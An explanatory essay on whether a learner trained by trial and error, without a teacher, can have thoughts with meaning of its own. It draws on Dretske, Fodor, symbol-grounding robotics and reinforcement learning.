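# Can a learner's thoughts have meaning of their own if it learns by trial and error, without a teacher?

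## What does it mean to say that a learner's meaning is borrowed?

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, a wish that a mosquito would go away is about the mosquito, and a memory is about something past. Cathal O'Madagain's *Intentionality*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with examples like these and traces the word to a Latin term for being directed at something. The word's resemblance to "intend" misleads newcomers, because intending to buy milk is only one of the states that are about milk, along with remembering milk and wanting it.

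A state's content is what it is about, or what it represents about that thing. Content determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken: the belief that the road is icy is correct if the road is icy and mistaken if the road is only wet. Thoughts can be mistaken, unlike much else that people describe as meaning something. Smoke in a forest means fire, and certain spots mean measles, but only where there is fire or measles. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, call this natural meaning, a term from the philosopher Paul Grice, and point out that it cannot be false. The sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false, and so can the thought. Any account of what thoughts mean has to allow for error, which is hard to do.

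Words, pictures and signposts have content too, and few people dispute where they get it. A stop sign is a red steel plate with eight sides, and it means *stop* only because drivers, police and road authorities treat it as meaning that. If they all agreed that from Monday red octagons would mark places to buy ice cream, the same plate would mean something else on Monday. But when a driver sees a lorry crossing ahead and thinks that she had better stop, no such agreement gives her thought its content. As Adams and Aizawa observe, people could think about how to get through an intersection before there were any arrangements about signs. Presumably somebody did, since otherwise nobody would have proposed the arrangements.

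The sign has derived intentionality, which means it is about something only because some other mind interprets it, uses it or assigns it a meaning. On the usual view, the driver's thought has original intentionality, which does not depend on another mind's interpretation. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that the two kinds really differ. Original intentionality is also called "underived", "unassigned" or "intrinsic", terms that all appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*.

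"Intrinsic" is the least suitable of these names, because it suggests that content lies wholly inside the head. Many philosophers deny that, often because of a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. He imagined a distant planet where people use the word "water" for a liquid that looks just like ours but has a different chemical make-up. They would describe their liquid exactly as most of us describe ours, yet their thoughts are about that liquid and ours are about H2O. If Putnam was right, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. But it need not depend on anyone's interpretation, so the thought's content can still be original.

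A taught learner seems to fall somewhere between the driver and the sign. Suppose a parent points to dogs in a picture book and says "dog" to a child. After some weeks, a state in the child's brain becomes active in response to dogs. Before the lessons, that state either didn't exist or meant nothing. A natural answer to why it now means *dog* is that dogs are what the parent was teaching, which looks uncomfortably like the answer about the steel plate.

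### Two meanings of "derived"

How bad this is for the child depends on which of two easily confused meanings "derived" has. Horst (1996) distinguished them in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* while discussing a dispute about computers. John Searle and Kenneth Sayre had argued that the symbols in a computer cannot show how thoughts come to mean anything, because the symbols have no meaning of their own. On Searle's account, an assertion is about Lincoln because it expresses a belief about Lincoln and the speaker intends the sounds to express that belief. Symbols in a computer get their meaning in the same way, from a designer, programmer or user. Sayre likewise traced whatever meaning such symbols have to interpretations that programmers and users impose.

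Here "derived" might describe how a symbol got its meaning. There is then one property, meaning something, which symbols and thoughts both have but come by differently. Horst gave this reading an exact form. A thing X has a semantic property P derivatively if and only if

- X has P, and
- there is something else, Y, that also has P, and Y's having P is at least part of the cause of X's having P.

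Something has a property intrinsically if it has that property and does not have it derivatively. This definition doesn't imply that derived content is inferior. The philosopher Richard Menary, quoted in the blog post *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (2011), took Adams and Aizawa to care about how a representation gets its content, and to see no difference in kind between derived and underived content.

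The definition is broad. If a neighbour tells you that the bridge is closed and you believe her, your belief is about the bridge partly because hers is, so yours is derived. The source can also be your own belief from yesterday, preserved in today's memory. Most of what anybody knows would count as derived in this sense, but nobody concludes from this that people have no thoughts of their own.

The other reading concerns what it is for a symbol to mean something at all. Horst takes his model from Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy". A person is healthy when her body is in good condition. Broccoli is healthy in the different sense that eating it helps keep bodies in good condition. You cannot explain what makes broccoli healthy without mentioning the health of the people who eat it, and it would be a mistake to think that they get their health from a supply of it inside the broccoli.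 Perhaps the meaning of symbols depends on minds in the same way. Saying that a symbol means *stop* would then just be saying something about what people mean by it or take it to mean.

Horst calls this conceptual dependence and frames it as a claim about words. The corresponding claim about things, which is the one that matters for learners, is that the attitudes of other minds are part of what makes the symbol mean *stop*. I will call this constitutive dependence, and the dependence in the first reading causal. A state depends causally on a teacher who helped to bring it about, and constitutively on a teacher whose intentions are part of what makes it mean what it does.

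Horst suspected that Searle and Sayre mostly had the causal claim in mind, and he thought it left their opponents with something to prove but did not refute them. Searle and Sayre had made a good case that speech, writing and the symbols in familiar computers get their meaning from minds, but they had not shown that every possible symbol must, and they had given no argument that thoughts never do. Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of the view that thinking is computation over inner symbols, could accept everything they said about speech and reply that symbols in the brain get their meaning in some other way. The constitutive claim would be a stronger objection to Fodor's view. If symbols mean something only because thinkers mean something by them, then explaining thoughts in terms of symbols is circular. But when Horst wrote the chapter, he found no fully developed version of this objection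 in print.

A thought can depend causally on another thought without depending on it constitutively. Suppose two friends are out walking, and one spots a hawk, thinks *hawk*, and nudges the other, who looks up and thinks *hawk* too. Her thought was about a hawk, and that is part of the cause of his being about a hawk, so his is derived by Horst's definition. But if she had mistaken the bird for a buzzard, or had wanted him to look at a balloon off to the left, and had nudged him in exactly the same way, he would still have looked up, seen the hawk and thought *hawk*. She is the reason he had the thought just then, but not the reason it was about a hawk.

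Suppose a man ties a knot in his handkerchief to remind himself of the dentist. If he had tied the same knot in the same handkerchief to remind himself of his sister's birthday, it would mean the birthday instead. The knot's meaning consists entirely in his intention.

We can test whether a learner's meaning is borrowed by asking whether it would change if the other mind's attitudes were different but the physical events were the same. These attitudes include past ones. Suppose a captain writes a coded entry in her log and dies without explaining it. The entry still means what she meant by it. For the same reason, a pupil's thoughts may still depend on the teacher for their meaning after the teacher has died or forgotten the lessons. To rule this out, we would have to show that the thoughts would have had the same content even if the teacher had gone through the same motions with a different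 lesson in mind. That is harder to establish, and people who argue that taught meaning is derived, based on what fixes content during the learning period, are in effect denying that the content would have been the same.

### Why a theory of content may not mention intentions

Most philosophers who try to explain original intentionality want to naturalise content, which means explaining it in terms that the natural sciences could accept, such as causes, laws or natural selection. They can't explain why a thought means that Colleen has measles by saying that it is about her having measles. Adams and Aizawa use Grice's account of speech as an example of an explanation that doesn't meet this standard. For Grice, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that very intention. This may be a good account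 of speech, but it doesn't naturalise content, because intentions and recognitions have contents themselves, which Grice left unexplained.

In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (1994) explains the restriction by comparing it to recipes. A recipe for cake cannot list a cake as an ingredient, not even a small one. Melting fudge in a pan gives you fudge, but it doesn't teach you how to make it. Dretske says that a recipe for thought likewise cannot include interpretive attitudes, "not even the attitudes and stances of others". Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* reprints the passage for students.

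If a child's state means *dog* because the parent intended it to, we have explained its content by appealing to another state that already has content. The parent's intention may in turn have got its content from the grandparents. Either this goes back forever, or some earlier state had its content for a different reason, which a theory of content needs to identify. So if there is any content at all, some of it is not borrowed, and a theory that stops at the teacher has not explained that part. This does not show that the child's content is original, since it is conceivable that a few early thinkers had original content and everyone since has borrowed theirs.

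The restriction is also narrow. It applies only to a naturalistic theory's account of what it is for a thought to have a content, which can't appeal to intentions or other minds. The theory can still allow that parents exist, that lessons cause concepts, and that people think about one another's intentions.

Whatever state dogs set off in the child, a fox in poor light will sometimes set it off too. A theory of meaning has to explain why the state means *dog*, so that the child is mistaken about the fox, rather than *dog or fox*, so that the child is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A naturalistic theory can't answer that the parent was teaching *dog*, because it has to explain meaning without relying on semantic notions. Adams and Aizawa report that none of the rival proposals is generally accepted, and that the recurring problem is the risk of assuming some semantic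 notion when separating the right causes from the wrong ones.

Not everybody accepts the restriction. Searle thinks that nothing can be a mental state unless it could become conscious, and O'Madagain notes that if aboutness depends on consciousness, and nobody can naturalise consciousness, then nobody can naturalise aboutness. Someone who holds this view can still ask whether a teacher's intentions are part of what a pupil's thought consists in, but the question is less pressing for them because they weren't promising a recipe.

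### Right answers and scores

The child with the picture book got the right answer from somebody else, but much learning happens without that help. Computer scientists distinguish instructive feedback, which gives the learner the right response, from evaluative feedback, which only measures how well the learner's own response went. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that instructive feedback comes from a standard of correctness, which specifies what the learner should have done, but evaluative feedback can come from a process that has no access to that standard.

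Suppose a learner has to set a dial that runs from 0 to 10. The right setting is 7 and the learner tries 4. Instructive feedback would be "7" or "up by 3". Evaluative feedback would be "off by 3", a mark out of ten, or just "no good". Barto points out that evaluative feedback, even when it gives the size of the error, does not give its direction. A learner told "off by 3" cannot tell whether to turn the dial up or down. It has to try another setting, say 5, and if that gets "off by 2", keep turning the dial up. More generally, a learner with only evaluative feedback has to try different actions, compare the results and favour whatever scored well.

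In trial-and-error learning, responses become more or less likely depending on their consequences. Its computational form is reinforcement learning. Barto preferred the term "generate-and-test" because he worried that "trial and error" also fits a neural network that learns from labelled examples, since the network produces an output, receives an error and adjusts. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning, or "learning with a teacher". In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto contrasts it with the method he is describing.

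Outside toy cases the score usually comes late, and it covers many actions at once. The standard way to write down what the learner is trying to maximise at time *t* is

*r*(*t*+1) + *γ* *r*(*t*+2) + *γ*² *r*(*t*+3) + …

where each *r* is the reward at a later step and *γ*, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much less a delayed reward counts. With *γ* at 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 81 per cent of what it would count at the next step. A board-game player who gets a single reward at the end of a forty-move win has to work out somehow which of the forty moves deserved the credit. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. It shows how far a score can be from a label: the score names no right move, and it does not even identify the moves that earned it.

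The charge of borrowed meaning is about whether there is a mind behind the feedback, not whether the feedback is instructive or evaluative. An animal trainer who says only "good" and "bad" gives nothing except evaluations, but has a definite lesson in mind. Somebody who forecasts tomorrow's weather gets instructive feedback, since the next day's weather provides the right answer, but nobody intends it as a lesson.

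### Four roles that go by the name of teacher

In the strict sense, a teacher is an agent who already has thoughts with content and who shows, labels, corrects or rewards so that the learner learns a particular lesson. But people use the word more loosely, and they call at least four different roles teaching. A dog learning to find truffles can illustrate most of them.

The handler may start by holding a truffle under the dog's nose, or by burying one and digging it up again while the dog watches. Whether she is labelling or demonstrating, she has truffles in mind and chose the sample because it was a truffle.

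Later the handler just follows the dog through the wood and gives it a biscuit when it digs in the right place. Ho and colleagues (2015) call a person in this role a teacher, and write of "teaching by evaluative feedback". One of the learners they model treats the feedback exactly like the reward in standard reinforcement learning, and tries to collect as much of it as possible over the long run. The handler's intentions affect a dog of that kind only through the biscuits she gives it. A cleverer dog might treat the biscuit as a message about what the handler wants. But that dog would already need thoughts about the handler, so its case could not explain where thoughts get their content in the first place.

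The handler gives out biscuits according to a rule, but someone else may have made it. The owner of the business, who may never have met the dog, might have decided on one biscuit for a ripe truffle and none for an unripe one. This separation of roles is common in reinforcement learning. An engineer writes a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and a program then hands out the numbers. Only the engineer had a lesson in mind. The question of whether her choice of rewards supplies the learner's meanings is one form of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how a system's symbols can mean something to the system itself and not only to its users.

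A wild boar in a wood also learns where truffles are. It roots about where the smell is strong, sometimes turns one up, and eats it. Nobody showed it a sample or keeps count of its finds. The soil responds to digging in a lawful way, but it has no thoughts about truffles and no plans for boars, even though people might say that experience taught the boar. Surroundings like these, which react to what a learner does but have no thoughts, purposes or interpretations, are called a non-intentional environment.

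Even the boar needs something that makes a truffle count as a success. Barto places the critic, his name for whatever scores behaviour, inside the animal. One part of the critic is fixed and assigns primary reinforcement, whose effect evolution has wired in. The other part learns to predict future reinforcement, and those predictions help to score an action straight away, so a promising smell could strengthen the boar's last move well before it eats anything. On this picture the boar rewards itself, but it remains a separate question whether evolution counts as the designer of its reward function.

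All four roles are causes of learning, but the question is which of them, if any, also helps constitute what the learner's states are about. Suppose the handler had used the same truffles and biscuits but had meant to train the dog to find anything with that smell, truffle or not. If the state in the dog's brain would then have meant something different, the dog's meaning is partly borrowed from her. If not, her role is only causal, like that of the friend who gave the nudge. We can ask the same about the owner who made the rule, but not about the soil, which has no attitudes to vary. The soil and the truffles may well help constitute what the boar's states are about, as the local liquid does in Putnam's story, but content that depends on them is not borrowed from anybody. So the meaning of a learner that works by trial and error is its own only if no labeller's, rewarder's or designer's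 intention helps constitute it.

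## Why would being taught make the learner's meaning derived?

Nobody disputes that a parent who teaches a child to recognise dogs helps to cause the child's thoughts about dogs. The argument that the parent's intentions are also part of what makes them thoughts about dogs arose from a dispute over a theory that gave intentions no role. Dretske (1983) summarised that theory in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, two years after publishing it as a book.

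### Dretske's learning period

Dretske starts from information, which on his view exists whether or not anybody notices it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in a wood even if no tracker ever comes by. A signal *r* carries the information that some object *s* has the property *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

where *k* stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. So a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. Dretske had several reasons for not settling for 0.9 or 0.99, one of which is that information should survive copying. If a signal made a fact 91 per cent likely, and a copy made the signal 91 per cent likely, the copy might leave the fact itself less than 90 per cent likely. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the information would have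 disappeared from a chain in which no single link had lost it.

Beliefs can be false, but information in this sense, like natural meaning, cannot, so a belief can't simply be a state that carries information. Slater (1990) explains in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske gets around this problem by distinguishing a type from its instances. If somebody says "There's tea in the pot" when the pot is empty, the words still mean that there is tea in it, because they are an instance of a sentence with that meaning. A pattern of brain activity could likewise get its content from its type, whatever caused this instance of it.

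Sentence types, like stop signs, get their meaning by convention. There are no conventions about neurons, so types of brain activity must get their meaning some other way. According to Slater, Dretske's answer is that a type of structure means whatever information was instrumental in forming it.

Adams and Aizawa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe how this would work, using dogs as the example. A learner trains, in good light and with nothing in the way, until it can tell real dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs. A teacher makes sure the training goes as planned. The training ends once some state in the learner has acquired the function of responding to dogs. If a fox later triggers that state, the state still means *dog*, and the learner is mistaken.

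Slater's example of a broken watch helps show the appeal of this. The watch stopped at 1:37, and the time is now 2:48. It is wrong for someone hurrying to a class but right for a detective who wants to know when it stopped, so whether it is in error depends on what its users want from it. Dretske was looking for errors that do not depend on what anybody wants, and a learner's history seems to offer them because it is a matter of past fact. His summary of the theory doesn't give the teacher any special part either. It requires only that a structure acquire its information-carrying role through learning.

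### Fodor's fox

Fodor (1984) attacked Dretske's proposal in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*. According to Adams and Aizawa, one of his objections is that there is no principled point at which learning stops. Suppose a child who is learning about dogs takes a fox for a dog on March 20th. If her learning ended on the 19th, she made a mistake. If it ended on the 21st, her state responded to the fox while its meaning was still forming, which is a reason to think that the state means *dog or fox* and that she was right. Real children mix correct and incorrect uses of a new word for some time, and some learning never ends.

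Adams and Aizawa call this a relatively technical objection. Many distinctions are useful despite having vague boundaries, including the one between children and adults. But here, moving the boundary by two days turns an error into a truth, so a vague boundary would leave many childhood thoughts neither true nor false.

Suppose, though, that the training ends at a definite point, and that afterwards the learner sees a fox at dusk and the state becomes active. Dretske needs this to be an error. Yet the same fox, seen in the same light just before the training ended, would also have activated the state. The training produced a learner that responds to dogs and to some foxes. We can say that it learned *dog* and then made a mistake, or that it learned *dog or fox* and got it right, and the training fits both descriptions equally well.

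Dretske's own definition makes the difficulty exact. Suppose that 95 of every hundred animals that would trigger the state are dogs and the other five are foxes. Then

P(dog | state) = 0.95, but P(dog or fox | state) = 1

and the state carries the information that the animal is a dog or a fox, without carrying the information that it is a dog. The first figure rises to 1 only if foxes do not count as possibilities during the lessons. Dretske did think that some possibilities don't count. The spring in a gauge might weaken, but we treat the spring as fixed when we ask what the reading tells us, and Dretske conceded that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" in deciding what to treat as fixed. This may do no harm in a theory of knowledge. In a theory of what a state means, somebody will ask whose purposes decide that foxes do not count, and the teacher's are the obvious candidates.

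A defender could say that a well-trained learner would not have responded to foxes during the lessons. The defender must then explain why it responds to one now, since otherwise there is no error to account for. Perhaps the lessons took place in good light and the fox appeared at dusk. But Fodor had a reply to theories that appeal to favourable conditions in this way. Even if the state means *dog* in good light, it might mean *dog or fox* at dusk. A theory needs some reason to apply the good-light meaning at dusk too, and the reason can't be that this gives the state the meaning we expected.

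Saying that the teacher meant the learner to learn *dog* would break the tie, but a naturalistic theory can't appeal to her intentions. It would also make the learner wrong about the fox in much the same way as the watch is wrong about the time, by the standard of somebody who wanted something from it. If the teacher had wanted the learner to learn *dog or fox* and had given it the same training, the same response to the same fox would have been correct. On that view, the learner's content depends constitutively on the teacher, and in that sense teaching would make it derived.

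Fodor's objection does not establish that pupils borrow their meaning from teachers. He was criticising a theory for having no legitimate way to break the tie, and that conclusion would also require that nothing else breaks it. Some philosophers doubt that anything a naturalist may use can do so. *Naturalizing Content* argues that theories based on information are unlikely to succeed, including those on which meaning is fixed in certain privileged situations. Slater, who also examined a later version of Dretske's theory, concluded that it shows at best that misrepresentation is logically possible, whereas Dretske needed it to be possible under the laws of nature.

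Fodor thought that something else did settle the meaning. From 1987 onwards, he proposed that a state means *dog* if foxes trigger it only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering the state, foxes would stop too, but dogs would go on triggering it if foxes stopped. This dependence has to hold at the time in question, however it arose, so a teacher could be part of the state's history without being part of its meaning. Critics, including Adams and Aizawa, asked what could produce such a dependence. The state is a chemical event in the brain, and foxes ought to be able to cause it whether or not dogs can. Answering that the learner mistakes foxes for dogs would assume that the state already means *dog*, so Fodor's theory may have the same fault that he found in Dretske's.

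### Two machines and their trainers

A similar issue comes up in robotics. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed fifteen years of attempts to give artificial agents symbols with a meaning of their own, and rejected every attempt in which they found meaning built in or supplied from outside. Two of the attempts they reviewed have a teacher much like Dretske's.

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad published the first, a simulated neural network that learned to name shapes, in 2000. It had 49 input units that served as a retina, six more for words, five hidden units, and outputs arranged like the inputs. The retina received circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles of various sizes and positions. The network first learned to sort the shapes into categories, and then to name each category. Finally, it learned from combinations of names such as "square is symmetric", so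 that "symmetric" would be connected to shapes through "square". Its designers called learning directly from the shapes "toil" and learning from combinations of names "theft".

Taddeo and Floridi objected that an outside agent who already understood the categories had trained the network and set the standard for correct outputs. If the names learned by toil had no meaning of their own, names learned by theft can't get meaning from them.

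Suppose the experimenters had meant "square" to stand for any figure with four equal sides, including a diamond. None of the training images was a diamond, so they could have used the same images and corrections, and every connection in the network would have ended up with the same strength. If the network later labelled a diamond "square", nothing inside it would settle whether that was a mistake. The experimenters could settle it, because they are the ones who read the labels. Since the network does nothing with shapes except label them, it is plausible that its labels get their meaning from the experimenters.

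The other case is Kismet, an expressive robotic head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kismet had internal variables called drives, such as its level of engagement with its surroundings, and it acted to correct any that went out of bounds. Paulina Varshavskaya used Kismet to study how a robot might begin to learn language as small children do, by using words to get things. To illustrate the method, Taddeo and Floridi imagine a trainer who shows Kismet a green object while saying "green". She then hides the object and brings it out again only if Kismet looks for it and makes a sound like "green".

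They conclude that this is not very different from loading a table of words and meanings into the robot, because the trainer supplied the link between the word and the object. They also argue that Kismet would not have learned a colour word at all. Shown several green things, it would pick out only the one it already knew, as if "green" were that object's name, as "Blackie" might name a black dog. They infer this from the robot's lack of representations and do not report a trial. Even if they are wrong about Kismet, the example raises Fodor's problem. The trainer used only one green object, so the lesson fits "green" both as a colour word and as that object's name. Teaching the word with a green cup and a green sock as well would rule out the name but leave other possible meanings, such as *green or blue*.

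However, Kismet's sound differs from a table entry. The entry has no effects until somebody looks it up, but when Kismet makes its sound, a hidden object comes back. It is fair to ask whether such consequences can give the sound a meaning for Kismet, even if a person arranged them.

In a simulation by Billard and Dautenhahn, also in the review, nine artificial agents shared an environment. One had a complete vocabulary for coloured patches and their locations from the start, and the other eight learned the words by imitating it. Taddeo and Floridi ask how the teacher got its language. If the teaching agent had no intentions, which seems a safe assumption, its pupils cannot have derived their meaning from its intentions. Any meaning they did derive must have come from the people who wrote the vocabulary.

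### Children have teachers too

A natural objection is that children also learn from teachers. If teaching made meaning derived, then the thoughts people have about volcanoes after learning about them at school would have only derived meaning.

Taddeo and Floridi reject the comparison between robots and children. They say we may assume that a human learner has an inborn disposition to acquire language, a well-developed language to learn, and a community of speakers who can pass it on, but we may assume none of these for a robot, because the problem is to explain how its capacity for meaning arises. This is a fair rule for people who claim to have solved that problem, but it doesn't show that the child's meaning is original. Two of the three assumptions, the language and its speakers, are just the sort of outside source from which a taught learner is said to borrow its meaning.

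The inborn disposition might matter more. Suppose children naturally group animals by kind, so that *dog* comes easily to them and *dog or fox* does not. Then a child and a learner without this tendency would end up in different states after the same lessons, because of the tendency rather than what the parent had in mind.

There is also reason to doubt that thought in general gets its meaning from teaching. Adams and Aizawa point out that creatures capable of thought appear to have evolved before systems of communication, and that human infants seem to represent things before they can speak. This leaves open whether a concept that a child learned from someone else has derived meaning, so the test is worth applying to such a concept.

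Imagine two parents teaching their children the word "dog". One wants it to mean *dog*. The other grew up calling foxes dogs and wants it to mean *dog or fox*, but there are no foxes in the picture book or on their street. Both parents point to the same pictures on the same days in the same tone of voice, and the children's brains end up alike in every respect that matters. Years later, each child sees a fox for the first time, and they react the same way. Is only one of them mistaken, because of a difference in what their parents intended but never expressed?

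The spoken word "dog" has its English meaning, which excludes foxes, so a child who calls a fox a dog has misused the word, whatever either parent meant by it. But it is hard to see how an unspoken difference in what her parents meant could affect the state that makes her hold out a hand or back away.

Someone might reply that it doesn't have to get in, since Putnam's distant planet was meant to show that two people can be alike inside and still think about different things. But the people in his story have dealt with different liquids all their lives, whereas the two children have seen the same dogs and the same pictures, and foxes played no part in either childhood. If what a thought is about depends on what the thinker has been in contact with, the children's thoughts are about the same animals.

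A better reply is that the parents differ in what they would have done. If a fox had trotted past during a lesson, one parent would have said "No, that's a fox" and the other would have nodded. Perhaps the first parent's child has a state that means *dog* because that parent would have corrected the mistake. But then the meaning depends on the disposition to correct, and a disposition doesn't need an intention behind it. Suppose the dogs on the street let children pat them and any fox would have run away. A child there would also have got different results with dogs and foxes, even though a fox that runs away isn't trying to teach anyone.

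Suppose a child on an island without foxes learns by herself to tell dogs from goats. Some state in her responds to dogs, and it would respond to a fox if there were one. As before, the state could mean either *dog* or *dog or fox*, but now there is no teacher whose intentions could break the tie. So the disjunction problem arises with or without a teacher.

The argument that a teacher's intention fixes content therefore works by elimination. It assumes that there is a definite answer to whether the state means *dog* or *dog or fox*, and that nothing else in the learner's life settles it. The first assumption is doubtful too. If a child has never encountered foxes, the meaning of the child's state may be unsettled where foxes are concerned. That is a defect, but it is different from having a borrowed meaning. A teacher who only arranges what the child sees and hears plays the same role as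 the sea does for the child on the island, although she does it more deliberately and with better results.

### Trainers who only reward and punish

A trainer who neither names nor demonstrates anything has fewer ways to convey what she has in mind, but people in this position still behave as if they were conveying it. Ho and colleagues tested this in two experiments with a virtual animal. People gave rewards and punishments for isolated actions in one experiment, and while the animal learned over time in the other. The researchers compared whether trainers expect the learner to try to collect as much reward as possible or to take each reward as a comment on what it has just done. People's feedback fitted the second expectation better in both experiments.

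The difference matters if the learner really is a collector of rewards. Suppose a handler gives her dog a biscuit, worth 1, for each step towards the truffle, and a scolding, worth −0.5, for each step away. As comments these make good sense. But consider a dog one step short of the truffle. Taking the last step earns 1 and ends the exercise. Stepping back, then forward, then back again for ever earns, with the discount factor *γ* at 0.9,

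−0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 + 0.729 − … = 0.4 / 0.19 ≈ 2.1

So a dog that cares only about the total will pace up and down beside the truffle and never dig it up. The handler meant to teach something else, but this is the behavior she rewarded. Any part of her intention that didn't affect how she gave out biscuits had no effect on what the dog learned, and it would be odd if it nevertheless fixed what the dog's states mean. The example doesn't show what those states are about.

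The trainer's intention can matter more when the learner treats rewards as comments. Suppose a boy thinks of a kind of thing, and a girl tries to guess it while he tells her only whether she is getting warmer or colder. She has a thought about *the kind he has in mind*, and which kind that is depends entirely on him. If he had been thinking of spoons instead of forks and had given the same answers so far, her thought would have been about spoons. What she is thinking about therefore depends constitutively on his mind, even though he gives her only evaluative feedback. But like the cleverer dog that reads biscuits as messages, she needs to have thoughts about the other mind before the game starts.

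For a dog that merely collects biscuits, the handler is part of the surroundings, but her own idea of a truffle guides what she rewards. This adds candidates for what the dog's state means. Besides *truffle* and *truffle or anything that smells like one*, it might mean *what she takes for a truffle*, or just *place where digging earns a biscuit*. If she sometimes rewards the wrong fungus by mistake, the training fits the last two better than *truffle*. A boar that eats what it finds doesn't raise this problem, because its reward doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. But something still has to make the boar's state mean *truffle* rather than *anything that smells like one*, and we can't even try to explain that by appealing to a handler's intention.

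## How can trial and error give an inner state something to mean?

A boar that digs where the smell is strong either finds food or doesn't, and no one has to grade the attempt. Dretske's 1981 theory gave such results no special role. It based a state's meaning on which signals reached the learner during training, and Fodor's fox example showed that this leaves several meanings possible. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske still held that learning gives a state its meaning, but he explained the learning differently. In this account, a state comes to mean something by taking control of what the animal does, and it takes control because the action succeeds.

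### How a state gets its job

Dretske worried that meanings might have no effects. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, illustrates the worry with an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if she had sung nonsense. A brain may be like the glass. A nerve cell responds to the chemicals that reach it, and it is hard to see what difference it could make that an earlier state in the brain is about a truffle a foot underground.

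Dretske's way out was to distinguish two kinds of answer to the question "Why did it do that?" Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens by itself on a hot afternoon. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and sent current to the motor. Dretske would call this a triggering explanation. It doesn't explain why the thermostat is wired to the garage door rather than to the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. Either would be a structuring cause, which is a cause of the wiring itself. Dretske conceded that meaning triggers nothing, but he thought it could help explain why an animal is wired as it is.

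His main example is a rat in a box with a lamp and a lever. Pressing the lever produces food only while the lamp is on.

Before any training, some state C in the rat's brain already depends on the lamp. C occurs when the lamp is on and would not occur if the lamp were off. Dretske calls this relation indication, and it is much the same as what his earlier book called information. Indication may hold only locally. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, repeats Dretske's example of a doorbell, which indicates that somebody is at the door but would not in a neighbourhood where animals kept leaning on the buttons. Indication can't be false, and it is very common. One wide ring in a tree trunk may indicate both that the tree grew strongly that year and that it rained heavily.

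At first C has nothing to do with the lever. As the rat wanders about, it eventually happens to press the lever while the lamp is on and gets food. If it presses while the lamp is off, it gets nothing.

The food strengthens whatever connection there is between C and the pressing movement. The rat has other states, perhaps one that responds to the smell of sawdust and another to the warmth of the floor, but these are active just as often when pressing fails. C is the state that correlates with the condition in which pressing works, so C comes to control the pressing. Dretske calls this recruitment. The structuring explanation of the rat's behaviour has to mention what C indicates, because that is why C, rather than the sawdust state, came to control the pressing.

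C controls the lever pressing because it indicates that the lamp is on, so indicating this is now C's function, and a thing can fail to perform its function. If a flash of sunlight on the glass sets off C while the lamp is off, C still has the function of indicating that the lamp is on, but it isn't doing so. The rat has got something wrong, so it presses the lever and no food comes. Dretske counts C as a belief at this stage, or at least a simple forerunner of one, because it represents how things are and guides what the rat does.

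In this example the food comes straight after the press. A boar that follows a faint smell eats only several moves later, which brings back the credit assignment problem. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a method from reinforcement learning that deals with it. The learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

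*R* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the situation it is in now, *a*′ is the best action available there, and *γ* is the discount factor. Suppose the boar has learned that digging at a certain kind of spot is worth 1. It then turns towards a faint smell, which it has so far valued at 0, and arrives at such a spot. It has eaten nothing yet, but with *γ* at 0.9 the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the value of turning goes up. By repeating this the learner passes credit back along the whole chain, and a meal can recruit a state that was active several moves before it.

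### What became of the teacher

The strip in a thermostat also has the function of indicating something, because an engineer knew that it bends with the heat and connected it for that reason. Her knowledge is a state with content, and the strip's function depends on it, so the strip's meaning is derived. In the rat, nobody has to know that C goes with the lamp, and the experimenter has probably never identified C. C gets its function because the food strengthens the connection of whichever state was active when pressing worked, so the explanation doesn't need a teacher's intentions.

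The experimenter who built the box may have had a lesson in mind, but her intentions matter only through what she arranged, and the same arrangement could have come about without them. In Stich's description, she closes one switch, which lights the lamp and also closes a second switch between the lever and the food. If an electrician had accidentally left two circuits touching in an abandoned laboratory, so that an old food dispenser worked only when a lamp was on, a rat that got in would have learned the same thing in the same way. Outdoors, an animal can learn by trial and error without any experimenter. In Butlin's example, a bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and comes to eat them selectively.

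Butlin gives a reason to doubt that trial and error, as opposed to being told the right answer, is what makes a learner's meanings independent of a teacher. He reduces Dretske's account to three conditions: some internal state is correlated with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into a thousand categories, learned from images with the correct labels attached. Some pattern of activity in the network is correlated with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation the pattern comes to cause the output "panda". So AlexNet meets all three conditions, although all its feedback was instructive.

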